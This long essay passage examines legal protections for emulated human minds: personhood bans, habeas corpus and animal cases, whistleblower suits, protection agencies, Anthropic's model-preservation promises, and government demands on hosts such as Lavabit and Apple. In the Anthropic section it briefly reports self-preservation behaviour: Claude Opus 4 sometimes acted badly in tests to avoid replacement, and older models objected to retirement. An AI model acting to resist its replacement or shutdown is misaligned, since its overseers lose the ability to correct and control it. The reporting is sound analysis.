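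A court could also strike the laws down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that brings cases for animals, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review reported that the case was still pending in June 2026. The federal constitution overrides state law. Its Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery by private owners as well as governments, and doesn't use the word "person". In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit seeking freedom for five SeaWorld orcas under the amendment, ruling that it protects only humans. An emulated woman who remembered a human childhood would have a stronger case than an orca, but she would still have to convince a judge that she was human.

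### Laws about brain data

Other lawmakers have tried to protect people's minds from technology. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain. Emotiv, the American company that sold it, kept his recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without paying for a better licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device.

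The ruling bound a foreign company, and Girardi didn't have to show that anyone had misused his recordings. That makes it a good precedent for a living person with a headset. But the same remedy would kill an emulated mind, because deleting all the data would delete the mind too. Data law treats information as separate from the person it describes, who goes on living after the company erases it.

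Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. In Colorado and California, neural data means information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. The scans described earlier record the structure of dead tissue and don't measure activity, and a running emulation has no nervous system to measure because a computer calculates its activity. These laws could help a volunteer earlier, if researchers recorded her living brain to tune the model that would later become her emulation. Even then, she couldn't sue a Colorado company under that state's privacy act, because only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce it.

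UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, but they have no legal obligation to comply. The recommendation concerns devices that read or influence nervous systems, so a government would have to interpret it very broadly to cover an emulated mind, which no longer has a nervous system.

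### Who may bring the case

Standing, the legal capacity to bring a case, decides whether a court will hear any of these arguments. A five-year-old can't instruct a lawyer, but a guardian can sue in her name because the law already regards her as a person. Appointing a guardian for an emulated mind wouldn't be enough unless the law also regarded the mind as a person. In Oregon, a guardian sued on behalf of a horse named Justice, seeking the cost of his care from a former owner who had pleaded guilty to neglecting him. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that an animal has no legal capacity to sue, so the horse couldn't claim anything for the harm, even though the state could punish the owner for it.

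A legislature can grant standing for one purpose without settling the plaintiff's wider legal status. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered a suit brought in the name of a macaque that had taken photographs of itself with a man's camera. The judges accepted, with evident reluctance, that the constitution doesn't prevent an animal from suing, but they dismissed the case because Congress hadn't authorised animals to sue under the Copyright Act. On this reasoning, if Congress authorised emulated minds to sue over unauthorised copying, federal courts would hear their claims.

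The Nonhuman Rights Project has tried a more direct route, habeas corpus, in which a judge orders a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. Someone else can usually ask for the order when the prisoner can't, which would suit an emulated mind whose operator controls all its messages. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two to reject a petition for the group's best-known client, Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and that any change for animals should come from the legislature. The dissenting judges replied that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law then treated as property.

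Colorado's Supreme Court reached the same result in January 2025, without dissent, for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's habeas law covers only persons, and the court held that an elephant isn't one, however sophisticated its mind.

An emulated human could answer some of this. When another New York court rejected a petition on behalf of a chimpanzee in 2014, it reasoned that legal rights go with the ability to bear legal duties, which an emulated adult could do as well as anybody. She could also tell the judge herself that she wanted to leave. But the Colorado ruling makes mental sophistication irrelevant, so she would have to persuade the court that she is human, which would be very hard where a legislature had defined a human being by species.

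The New York court's advice to go to the legislature also has a drawback, since a legislature can ban personhood. Liebman reports that the sponsor of Utah's ban cited Happy's petition when he introduced it, as an example of what he wanted to stop. Liebman urges judges not to leave the question to legislatures. That seems reasonable in states without such a ban, since judges developed habeas corpus.

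Winning in court might not achieve much for an emulated mind. In 2015 a New York court ruled against a chimpanzee named Kiko, partly because his lawyers wanted to move him to a sanctuary, not to set him free. An emulated mind can never be free in that sense, because she always needs a host. An operator could also obey an order to release her by handing over one copy and keeping another.

### Suits for a share of the damages

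Chomanski proposes that the law let outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of any damages. He suggests this for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts or complain, but it would also suit any mind whose operator had cut it off from the outside world. Outsiders would have a reason to look for victims, so operators would have to fear being sued. If the damages were $1 million, the outsider kept a quarter and the investigation cost $50,000, suing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of winning was above 20%.

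The American False Claims Act already does something similar for fraud against the federal government. A private person who exposes the fraud can sue in the government's name and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such people have standing, because the government has in effect transferred part of its claim to them. A legislature could likewise make abusing an emulated mind an offence with a civil penalty, and let anyone who proved the abuse keep a share. The mind wouldn't need to be a legal person, because the penalty would belong to the state and an ordinary human would bring the suit. That makes Chomanski's idea more practical than a campaign for full personhood, and it might work even in Utah. It would fail under Ohio's bill, which would declare emulated minds unable to feel and so leave courts no cruelty to punish.

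Chomanski himself worries that the people who sue would profit from abuse and so have a reason to want it. They could earn more just by waiting to sue. If damages were $1,000 for each day of abuse and the outsider's share was a quarter, someone who discovered a victim and waited 100 days before suing would earn another $25,000 while she suffered. A fixed reward for each victim, payable only to the first person to report her, would remove that reason to wait, but it would not stop a dishonest rival from planting a stolen mind on a company's servers and then claiming to have discovered it.

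He thinks insurers might help control these temptations by selling liability cover to people who build emulations. An insurer would want to inspect its customers and could charge careless ones more. But insurance usually excludes harm that the customer causes deliberately, so sadists would have to pay for the harm themselves and might be unable to. Outsiders looking for a reward would also ignore operators with no money, including most thieves.

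### Owning the machine

In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg proposes that emulated persons should have "legal protection or ownership" of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Ownership would help most if the operator went bankrupt, because a failed data centre's creditors couldn't sell machines that belonged to a customer.

The price would rule this out at first. On the earlier estimate, a human emulation needs about 10,000 of today's AI chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million, not counting the building, the power supply or the engineers. An emulation who owned her hardware could also lose it to her creditors, unless the law stopped them from seizing it.

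In a state that denied her personhood, she couldn't own the chips herself. A company could own them and promise to follow her wishes. Idaho's ban doesn't apply to companies, and Liebman cites the scholar Linda Halsey's argument that it therefore conflicts with the legal status of corporations run by AI systems. But somebody has to direct the company, and Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from doing so. The human directors would have the same control over her that an ordinary operator has.

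Sandberg's other option, legal protection, doesn't require the mind to own its hardware, so it would also work on rented machines. Tenancy law offers a model. In most places, a landlord can't evict a tenant without a court order. The law could forbid anyone to switch off, sell or seize hardware that is running a mind until the mind has other hardware to run on. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays for the electricity in the meantime.

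Chomanski objects that ordinary people would have to make and enforce such protections, and if we can't trust them with power over emulations, we can't trust them to do this either. But every law depends on ordinary people, and laws against assault still prevent some assaults. A more serious weakness is that an emulation's rights over the machine she runs on don't protect copies of her on other machines, so someone could steal her snapshot and run it elsewhere without touching her hardware.

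### A copy abroad

Suppose Ruth, an emulated bookkeeper, runs in a data centre in Colorado. An administrator copies her snapshot onto disks and sells it to a company in another country, which starts 200 copies of her and puts them to work without pay. Ruth hears about it from a former employee of the company.

| Who might sue or prosecute | For what | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's host | Breach of the administrator's contract; theft of a trade secret | It may prefer to hide the theft, and would keep any damages |
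| Ruth | Invasion of her privacy | No court has accepted an emulated person as a plaintiff |
| A trustee she appointed before her scan | Breach of the hosting contract | The contract doesn't bind the foreign company |
| The 200 copies | Forced labour | Their operator carries their messages, and local law may treat them as software |
| American prosecutors | Theft of a trade secret | They need the other country's help to arrest anyone there |

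The host has the best claim. American trade-secret law applies to conduct abroad if someone committed part of the theft in the United States, and the administrator copied the file in Colorado. The main federal hacking law might not apply to him, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a person doesn't break it merely by misusing files he has permission to open. Ruth's strongest legal protection may therefore be trade-secret law, which would protect her as her host's confidential information.

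Her host could sue in Colorado, but a Colorado judgment would be hard to enforce against a company with no assets in America. The 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments wouldn't help, because the United States has signed but not ratified it, and it excludes privacy and intellectual property. Its rule on injuries covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and a foreign court could easily find that a mind made of data had suffered none of these. The host would probably have to sue again in the company's own country, under whatever trade-secret law that country has.

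Criminal law might be more effective, for a similar reason. Countries usually extradite a suspect only if what he did is a crime in both. If the company's country regards Ruth's copies as software, working them without pay isn't a crime there, but dealing in stolen data may be. Around 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which commits them to help one another preserve and collect electronic evidence.

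The host would have to prove that the snapshot left Colorado and that the company is using it. Access records and the former employee could help show that it left. To show that the company is using it, a friend of Ruth's could pose as a customer and ask one of the bookkeepers about something only Ruth would know. The company might have told its copies to deny everything, but a right answer would be strong evidence. Because a trade-secret case is about possession and use, nobody would have to prove how the company treated the copies, which would be much harder.

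If the host wins, it can ask the judge to order the company to destroy the stolen files. That is a normal remedy for a stolen customer list, but here it would kill 200 people who have lived separate lives since the company started them. Ruth might still want the files destroyed, to protect her secrets and end her copies' captivity. The copies might disagree, but none of them would be a party to the case. A careful judge could instead order the company to pause the copies and send their encrypted states to a neutral custodian. Somebody would then have to decide for the paused bookkeepers whether to wake them and who should run them.

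## Guardians, licences, protection agencies and operators' promises

A custodian in charge of Ruth's 200 paused copies could leave them paused for a century, or delete them to save money on disks. The judge would presumably pick someone who seemed honest, but Ruth's first host seemed honest too. Chomanski objects that legal protections depend on people as fallible as the operators, and he extends this objection to everyone who would license, inspect or punish those operators. Some of these guardians would be selfish, and others would mean well but not know enough to help. A supervisor appointed to watch them could fail in the same ways.

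He argues that institutions can only make a difference in a world like ours, where most people are mainly self-interested. If everyone always acted justly, no one would need inspectors, and if everyone enjoyed cruelty, the inspectors would be cruel too. He concludes that institutions should make it in people's interest to protect emulated minds.

A guardian can help protect an emulated mind without being more trustworthy than the operator, provided the two are unlikely to fail together. This makes the regress of guardians needing guardians less damaging. Suppose 10% of operators would abuse a mind, and an inspector misses or ignores abuse 30% of the time. Abuse then goes unreported at 3% of operators. A second inspector with the same faults, working independently, reduces that to 0.9%, but may add nothing if the operator pays both inspectors. Guardians can also have narrower powers than operators.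 An official who can report an operator but has no keys or saved copies of the mind could be bribed to keep quiet about torture, but couldn't carry it out himself.

### Licences, inspections and punishment

Chomanski suggests a model with three parts: a licence to keep out people who are obviously unfit, monitoring to catch those who get through, and punishment for those whom monitoring doesn't deter. He rejects a free-for-all, and he also rejects a ban, which he thinks could push the work into a black market.

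The licence resembles a proposal that the philosopher Hugh LaFollette made in 1980 to license parents. In reply, Chomanski borrows Christopher Freiman's argument that politics often shapes the regulation of parenting more than evidence does. If the right to create emulated minds brought money or prestige, companies would try to influence whoever granted it. Licensing can also make a mind more vulnerable by Chomanski's own measure. If only three companies can afford to qualify as hosts, a mind that wants to leave one of them has only two alternatives.

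To assess monitoring and punishment, he looks at how existing institutions have performed. He cites a 2018 review by Jesse Russell and colleagues, and studies it refers to, as finding that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He adds anecdotes from a parental rights campaign group about officials abusing their position, but these show only that such abuse can happen. The studies are stronger evidence, but agencies tend to investigate the families in most trouble, so it is hard to know how those children would have fared without an investigation. A study of investigated families also would not show how many other parents behave better because they could be investigated.

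Chomanski also points out that parents usually love their children, while the maker of an emulation may feel nothing for it. He takes this as a reason to expect worse results from a protection service for emulated minds. It is at least as good a reason to want one, since affection would protect emulations less than it protects children.

Research ethics boards are another candidate, because the first emulations will probably be research subjects. The philosopher John Basl has warned that without such oversight researchers are less likely to consider the welfare of artificial minds. Chomanski cites one severe critic of the boards, Todd Zywicki, and several authors who say that nobody has a workable way to measure how well boards protect people. Without such a measure, we don't know whether they work. But boards approved the brain-implant trials that had no plan for the patients afterwards,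 which suggests that they can overlook the kind of planning an emulated mind would need.

His last example is the US Animal Welfare Act. He notes its gaps in coverage and cites two legal scholars who argue that officials underenforce it and a third, Justin Marceau, who argues that it harms animals. A weak law could do harm by reassuring the public that someone is looking after the animals, and licensing operators might reassure the public about emulated minds in the same way.

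This list is discouraging, but it doesn't compare official protection with no protection or with a private market. Carver and Handley's study is a partial counterexample, because torture was less common under fallible governments whose officials followed the safeguards.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, are more willing to rely on the state. They tentatively suggest that digital minds may need something like child protective services, with the power to inspect privately owned computers. To protect the owner's privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind. It would have full access, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Anyone could read its source code to check how it worked.

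If the inspector ran on the operator's hardware, though, the operator could manipulate it as he does his victims, by showing it a false scene or restarting it until it reported that all was well. To prevent this, the inspector would need its own single timeline and some way to tell that it was seeing the real machine. If the inspector were conscious, the state would also be making a mind look at one cruelty after another and then erasing its memory, which is close to what the inspector was sent to prevent.

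### Buying protection

Chomanski prefers to rely on competition, which does not require anyone to be kind. He assumes that emulated minds can earn money and would pay for safety. Entrepreneurs would set up protection agencies to serve them, and an agency that neglected its customers would lose them to its rivals. Agencies would also look for badly treated minds, since each one is a potential customer.

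The mind first needs something to spend. If it costs $50,000 a year to run, a worker at the bottom of Hanson's wage range earns $55,000 and has $5,000 left for protection and everything else, while one at the top has $150,000. After that, an unprotected mind has to get through several steps, and its host can interfere with each of them:

1. **Keeping its wages.** The work leaves through the host's connection and the payment comes back the same way, so the host can take it.
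2. **Hearing about rivals.** The host can delete an agency's advertisement, invent bad reviews of it, or set up a fake agency of its own. It can also rewind the mind until it turns a genuine offer down.
3. **Signing a contract.** A host that can read the mind's state can copy its signing key and cancel the contract in its name.
4. **Letting the agency check on it.** The agency sees whatever the host shows it. A secret copy elsewhere in the building would never appear.
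5. **Leaving.** The old host has to send the latest state, but it could send last month's and blame a fault. It could also send the right one and keep a copy, in which case the customer has left and is still there.

An unprotected mind can't change hosts as easily as an unhappy customer can switch banks, because it can move only if the host it is trying to escape cooperates. The secure home, the single timeline and the regular message to an outsider would remove most of the obstacles to leaving. The host could then do little except cut the connection, and the agency would notice when the messages stopped. Competition could work well once those protections are in place, but it can't replace them.

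The steps are easier for someone who plans ahead. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire an agency before their scan. Even someone who thought the emulation would be a new person could do this, as parents choose a guardian for a child who isn't born yet. She could compare agencies, sign the contract and put the money in trust while no operator controlled her messages. But she would be choosing for a mind that might live for centuries, and that mind would have to find the next agency itself.

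A host might also outbid the customer by bribing the agency. Suppose the agency would lose $10 million in future profits if its customers learned that it had ignored abuse. If the chance of discovery is 50%, a bribe must exceed $5 million to be worth taking. If the host can cut that chance to 1% by erasing the victim's memory, anything over $100,000 is enough. Reputation protects people only when misconduct comes to light, and an operator can often prevent that.

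Chomanski calls the scheme schematic, with many details still to fill in. The largest is what the agency does if a host refuses to let it in or to release the mind. It would have to go to court or use force. Going to court makes the scheme depend on the kind of central authority he hoped to avoid relying on, and if the agency can force its way in, its customers need protection from it.

### Choosing a country

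Chomanski also suggests letting emulated minds choose their citizenship. Countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well, under the slogan "no protection without taxation". Citizenship alone would give a mind little protection, because its new country has no authority over a data centre in another country. The mind would have to move to hardware in the new country, which again requires the old host to let it go.

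Operators can choose countries too. Chomanski worries that governments might narrow their definition of abuse to attract emulation research, and says he isn't sure how to solve this. Similarly, shipowners can register a vessel in a country with light rules and low taxes, whatever the crew would prefer. Competition between countries benefits whoever chooses the country, so it would help emulated minds only if they, rather than their operators, decided where they ran.

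### Minds that can't pay

An emulated dog can't compare agencies, sign a contract or apply for citizenship, so Chomanski accepts that his market would probably fail to protect emulated animals. He suggests lawsuits by outsiders instead. He also suspects that if any existing proposal for representing animals in politics turned out to prevent abuse, it would work for emulated animals too.

The market also leaves out many human emulations. An emulated child, an emulated person with dementia or a copy run for one afternoon's experiment has no income to pay an agency. Neither does a stolen mind working without pay, which needs protection most. In states that deny personhood to software, even a well-paid emulation might be unable to sign a valid contract. Charities could pay for some of these minds, and a government could hand out vouchers, but taxpayers would have to care about emulated minds,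 and someone would have to choose an agency for those that can't choose for themselves, such as an emulated mouse.

Protection agencies can also have trouble helping emulated minds that consent to their treatment. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard, even for minds as capable as a human adult. Someone may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant person may copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want workers like her. Each copy might sincerely refuse an agency's help.

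### Making officials answerable

Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) have an older answer to the problem of the guardians, from a tradition that Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s. They hold that a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if he never uses it. An emulated mind with a kind but unrestricted operator would be unfree in this sense. Officials need some discretion, but republicans would let citizens contest how they use it, so that officials must justify their decisions by goals the public understands. The public could then challenge the guardians who watch the operators.

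Chomanski doubts that voters would find out whether the inspection of data centres was working. Most know little about even basic policy, and their ignorance is rational, because studying an issue takes hours and one vote almost never decides an election. They would have even less reason to study the inspections. His market has a real advantage here for the minds that can use it, because a customer who chooses her own protection agency decides the outcome and lives with it, which gives her a strong reason to study the choice.

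But contesting a decision doesn't require most voters to take an interest. Few people follow prison policy, yet monitors and campaigners seem to have helped reduce police torture in parts of Georgia. A few determined people can be enough if the law lets them see the records and appeal to someone who can overrule the official. For emulated minds, this would mean an inspectorate that must publish its refusals to act, and a court that will hear any citizen's complaint about a refusal.

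Emulated minds would be the most motivated critics if they could vote. But Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Otherwise, an operator with 10,000 obedient copies could have them vote against the inspectors who oversee him. Letting emulated minds appeal against decisions but not vote would avoid this problem, because a judge would find 10,000 copies of one complaint no more persuasive than one.

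### What one AI company has promised

Operators could also restrain themselves. No one runs an emulated mind, so the only examples come from companies that run AI systems, whose consciousness is much more doubtful. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, has made the most detailed promises. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses widely internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that define a trained model, so a file of them is roughly comparable to a stored scan.

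Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about how the company develops and uses later models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and better support for users who were attached to particular models. The company did both. Anthropic gave several reasons for the commitments, including research, users' attachment to models, and the models' own welfare, which it called the most speculative. A more practical reason was safety, because in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 had sometimes behaved badly to avoid replacement when the testers left it no other option.

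The company has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter, because Opus 3 had expressed a wish to share its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. The company says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models. It also says it isn't committing to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number.

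In most cases, then, the promise covers storing the model but not running it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for software developers, defines a retired model as one that is no longer available for use. An emulated mind under the same terms would be a paused file, with no set date for running it again. That is better than deletion for someone who hopes for a kinder future, but worse for someone who fears theft, because somebody could steal the file for as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic makes this decision for its models, but an emulated person should be able to choose between storage and deletion herself.

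The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments as steps beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, while asking for more access to old models. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, is much more critical. Writing for Anima Labs, a small research group, she reports that many older Claude models strongly object to their own retirement and that newer ones object less. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. (The essay is unfinished, and the group's founders hadn't reviewed it.)

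Her data can't show whether any model minds anything, since language models can produce objections without feeling them. Anthropic also says it is responding to the bad behaviour partly by training models to relate to retirement more positively. After such training, a model's interview answers partly reflect the training, just as an edited mind's contentment partly reflects the edit.

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and in October 2026 it changed its usage policy to forbid customers from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Mowshowitz, who quotes this wording in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*, considers it a high bar. Geo News' *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026) reports that the rule will still be enforced mainly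 through Claude's ability to leave. An exit that the victim controls is a good idea, and Christiano's secure home includes one. But Claude's exit protects it from customers rather than from Anthropic, which could remove the exit.

### Who could enforce them

An operator can change a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In November it still chose to postpone training its next generation of models until January, partly to protect model weights better, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Outsiders could neither have forced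 that delay nor stopped the company from dropping its pledge.

The promises about retired models are no easier to enforce. The models can't sue, and a statement on a website is not a contract with them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists what they must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people or others "materially affected" by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A generous director might count a model among those affected, but the model couldn't sue a director who refused to.

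Under Delaware law, where the company is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests. At a listed company of this size, shares worth $2 million are enough. If an emulated mind's host were the same type of company, a friend of the mind could buy enough shares to sue. She would probably lose, because the court would accept any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

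A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. This is a stronger check than a mission statement, but the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and by Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

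The trust exists to keep Anthropic balanced between its goals, and the goal in the charter is the benefit of humanity. Looking after models isn't the trust's job either. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a self-assessment with the trustees' comments at the end, has five main headings, none of them model welfare. In its share filing, the company treats the subject partly as a business risk. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, it could face new regulation and questions about "digital slavery" if people came to believe that models were sentient. An operator that profits from a mind's work has a financial reason to hope that the mind can't suffer, so it shouldn't be the one to decide that question.

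The promise lasts for the lifetime of the company, so bankruptcy would end it. Ross Doerr learned how little protection that gives when the maker of his retinal implant ran out of money. A failed AI company's weights might be among its most valuable assets, so a liquidator would be more likely to sell them than to delete them, and the buyer wouldn't have promised anything.

### Promises that are harder to break

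An operator that intends to keep its promises can give someone else the power to enforce them. The arrangements below differ mainly in who has that power and whether it lasts after the operator is gone.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Can the operator cancel it alone? | If the operator goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Usually nobody | Yes | It ends |
| Trust that holds the mind's money or keys | The trustee, and a court if the trustee fails | No | It survives, because creditors can't take what the operator doesn't own |
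| Trust that appoints the operator's directors | The trustees, through the board | Not if the rules are well drafted | It loses most of its power to the liquidator |
| Contract that names an outside beneficiary | The beneficiary | Not if changes need the beneficiary's consent | The beneficiary waits with the other creditors |
| Insurance that pays for a new host | The beneficiary, against the insurer | It may be able to stop paying the premium | It pays, if the insurer is solvent |

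A trust has the most power over an operator when it holds something the operator needs. A trustee who controls the mind's money can stop the monthly payments, and one who holds a share of a decryption key can prevent anyone from reading the mind. A trust that can only appoint directors is weaker, because the managers those directors supervise control most of the information they receive. Trustees can also be lazy or corrupt, so the mind would be wise to appoint several and let a majority replace any one of them.

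A contract works better if the person who can sue is someone the law recognises. Suppose a woman signs with a host before her scan, and the contract requires the host to pay her daughter $10 million if it copies or deletes the emulation without permission. If the daughter has a 5% chance of proving a breach, the host faces an expected loss of $500,000, which would deter a breach worth $100,000 to the host but not one worth $1 million. Raising the sum to $100 million might not help, because courts can refuse to enforce a payment out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The host could also be unable to pay. It could deposit the money with a bank beforehand, but that would make hosting more expensive.

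The emulation may outlive the daughter. A charity or a rival host would last longer as a beneficiary. The rival has a stronger motive to look for breaches, but it might also stage one, because it would gain from a breach.

Insurance is most useful for honest failure. Suppose a mind needs $150,000 to cover a transfer and two years with a new host, and its present host has a 2% chance of failing in any year. The insurer's expected cost is $3,000 a year, so even a worker with $5,000 to spare could perhaps afford the policy. The policy should require the insurer to get the mind running again, not just pay out, because money is no use to someone who has been deleted. It should also let the mind's trustee pay the premium if the host stops paying.

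The calculation assumes that hosts fail independently. If a flaw in shared software ruined most of them in the same week, the insurer would owe money to thousands of minds at once and might become insolvent, and few working hosts would be left to hire.

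## When governments put pressure on operators

Even an honest, solvent and well-insured host can receive a court order. The trustee who holds the mind's money and the keyholders who guard its privacy must obey the same courts.

### Four things a government might demand

A government could want the host to hand over a copy of an emulated mind, provide a way past its protection, treat it differently, or end it.

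| Demand | Legal lever | Informal lever |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a copy | A search warrant or subpoena for stored data | A quiet request, which the host can grant if the law treats the file as its own property |
| Open or weaken the protection | An order to give technical help, or to keep a way in | Threats of stricter legislation |
| Change how the host treats the mind | Licence conditions, or emergency powers over industry | Withholding contracts from hosts that refuse |
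| Switch the mind off | Seizure, an injunction or economic sanctions | Pressure on the host's bank, landlord or power company |

If the mind lives in Christiano's secure home, police who demand a copy get a file they can't read. But they can still run the file and question the occupant from the same saved moment as often as they like, unless the home also enforces a single timeline.

A government that demands a change in the mind's treatment could demand that the host edit it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that governments could forcibly instil loyalty in editable minds. As one safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved version of the mind review the effects of an edit and veto it. But a host under orders could keep restarting the earlier version until it approved, so this safeguard also requires a single timeline.

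Encryption cannot protect an emulated mind from a government order to switch it off. American sanctions, for example, can forbid American companies from serving a named foreigner. A human under sanctions loses a bank account and perhaps an email address. If an order named the trust that paid an emulated mind's bills, every American host would have to stop running the mind.

### Lavabit, 2013

Lavabit was a small American email company with more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013, a judge ordered it to let the FBI record whom one customer wrote to and when, but not what the messages said. According to the Fourth Circuit's appeal ruling, *In Re* (2014), the owner, Ladar Levison, led agents to believe that he could decrypt the information but said he wouldn't defeat his own system. He later offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's sixty days. The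 government refused because it wanted the data immediately and couldn't check what he supplied.

Lavabit protected the connections of all its users with five pairs of keys, so anyone who had them could read everybody's traffic. On 16 July the government got a warrant for the keys. Levison objected that this would expose every customer, but the judge thought it reasonable to expect the government to collect only the suspect's data. On the deadline, Levison handed over eleven pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. The court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later he gave the FBI usable keys and shut the company down.

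The appeal court upheld the penalties in April 2014. It didn't decide whether the law on technical assistance can make a company hand over its keys, because Lavabit hadn't properly raised the point in the lower court, as Stanford Law School's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* notes.

Levison could at least spare his customers any further surveillance through Lavabit by closing it in protest, but a host that closed would stop every mind it was running. Delay would also achieve less. The FBI permanently lost six weeks of data while Levison resisted, whereas a host that keeps snapshots of its minds would still have last month's to hand over when it gave in.

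Designers can avoid shared keys by giving each mind its own, so that an order about one suspect doesn't give a government access to all the others. Christiano's two-secret devices have Lavabit's weakness, because a government that obtained the manufacturer's signing key could rewind every mind that relied on the devices.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode. The phone made users wait after several wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove both obstacles and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders.

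Apple refused, arguing that Congress had never authorised such a demand and that the same tool could open other phones. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government said that an outside party had shown it another possible way to unlock the phone. A week later it said the method had worked and dropped the case, so no appeal court ruled on the order. Another magistrate, in Brooklyn, had refused a similar request in a drug case.

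The FBI wanted unlimited guesses at an iPhone's passcode, much as an interrogator could make unlimited attempts by rewinding an emulated mind. It needed Apple's help because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Apple didn't know the passcode, but it could change the software that limited the number of guesses.

A secure home could have the same weakness. If its maker can send signed updates, a court can order the maker to send one that lets the police in. Blocking all updates would prevent this, but then nobody could repair the home's security flaws. A mind could reduce the danger by accepting an update only after several independent keyholders had approved it and the home's maker had published it for everyone to examine. These safeguards would make it hard to hide a special update for one suspect.

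### Britain's notice to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, and it can require the company to remove encryption that it applied. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that a notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance. The home secretary must consult the company first, and a judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance cases.

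Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the keys to a customer's online backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple can truthfully answer a warrant by saying it can't read them. Britain reportedly gave Apple a notice in late 2024, and the Washington Post revealed it in February 2025. Apple withdrew the setting from British customers the same month. A court filing later described the notice as applying to customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

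The American government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Weeks later Britain issued another order, which reportedly covers only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal stated publicly that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*), and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027. Until then the notice stands and British customers remain without the setting, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

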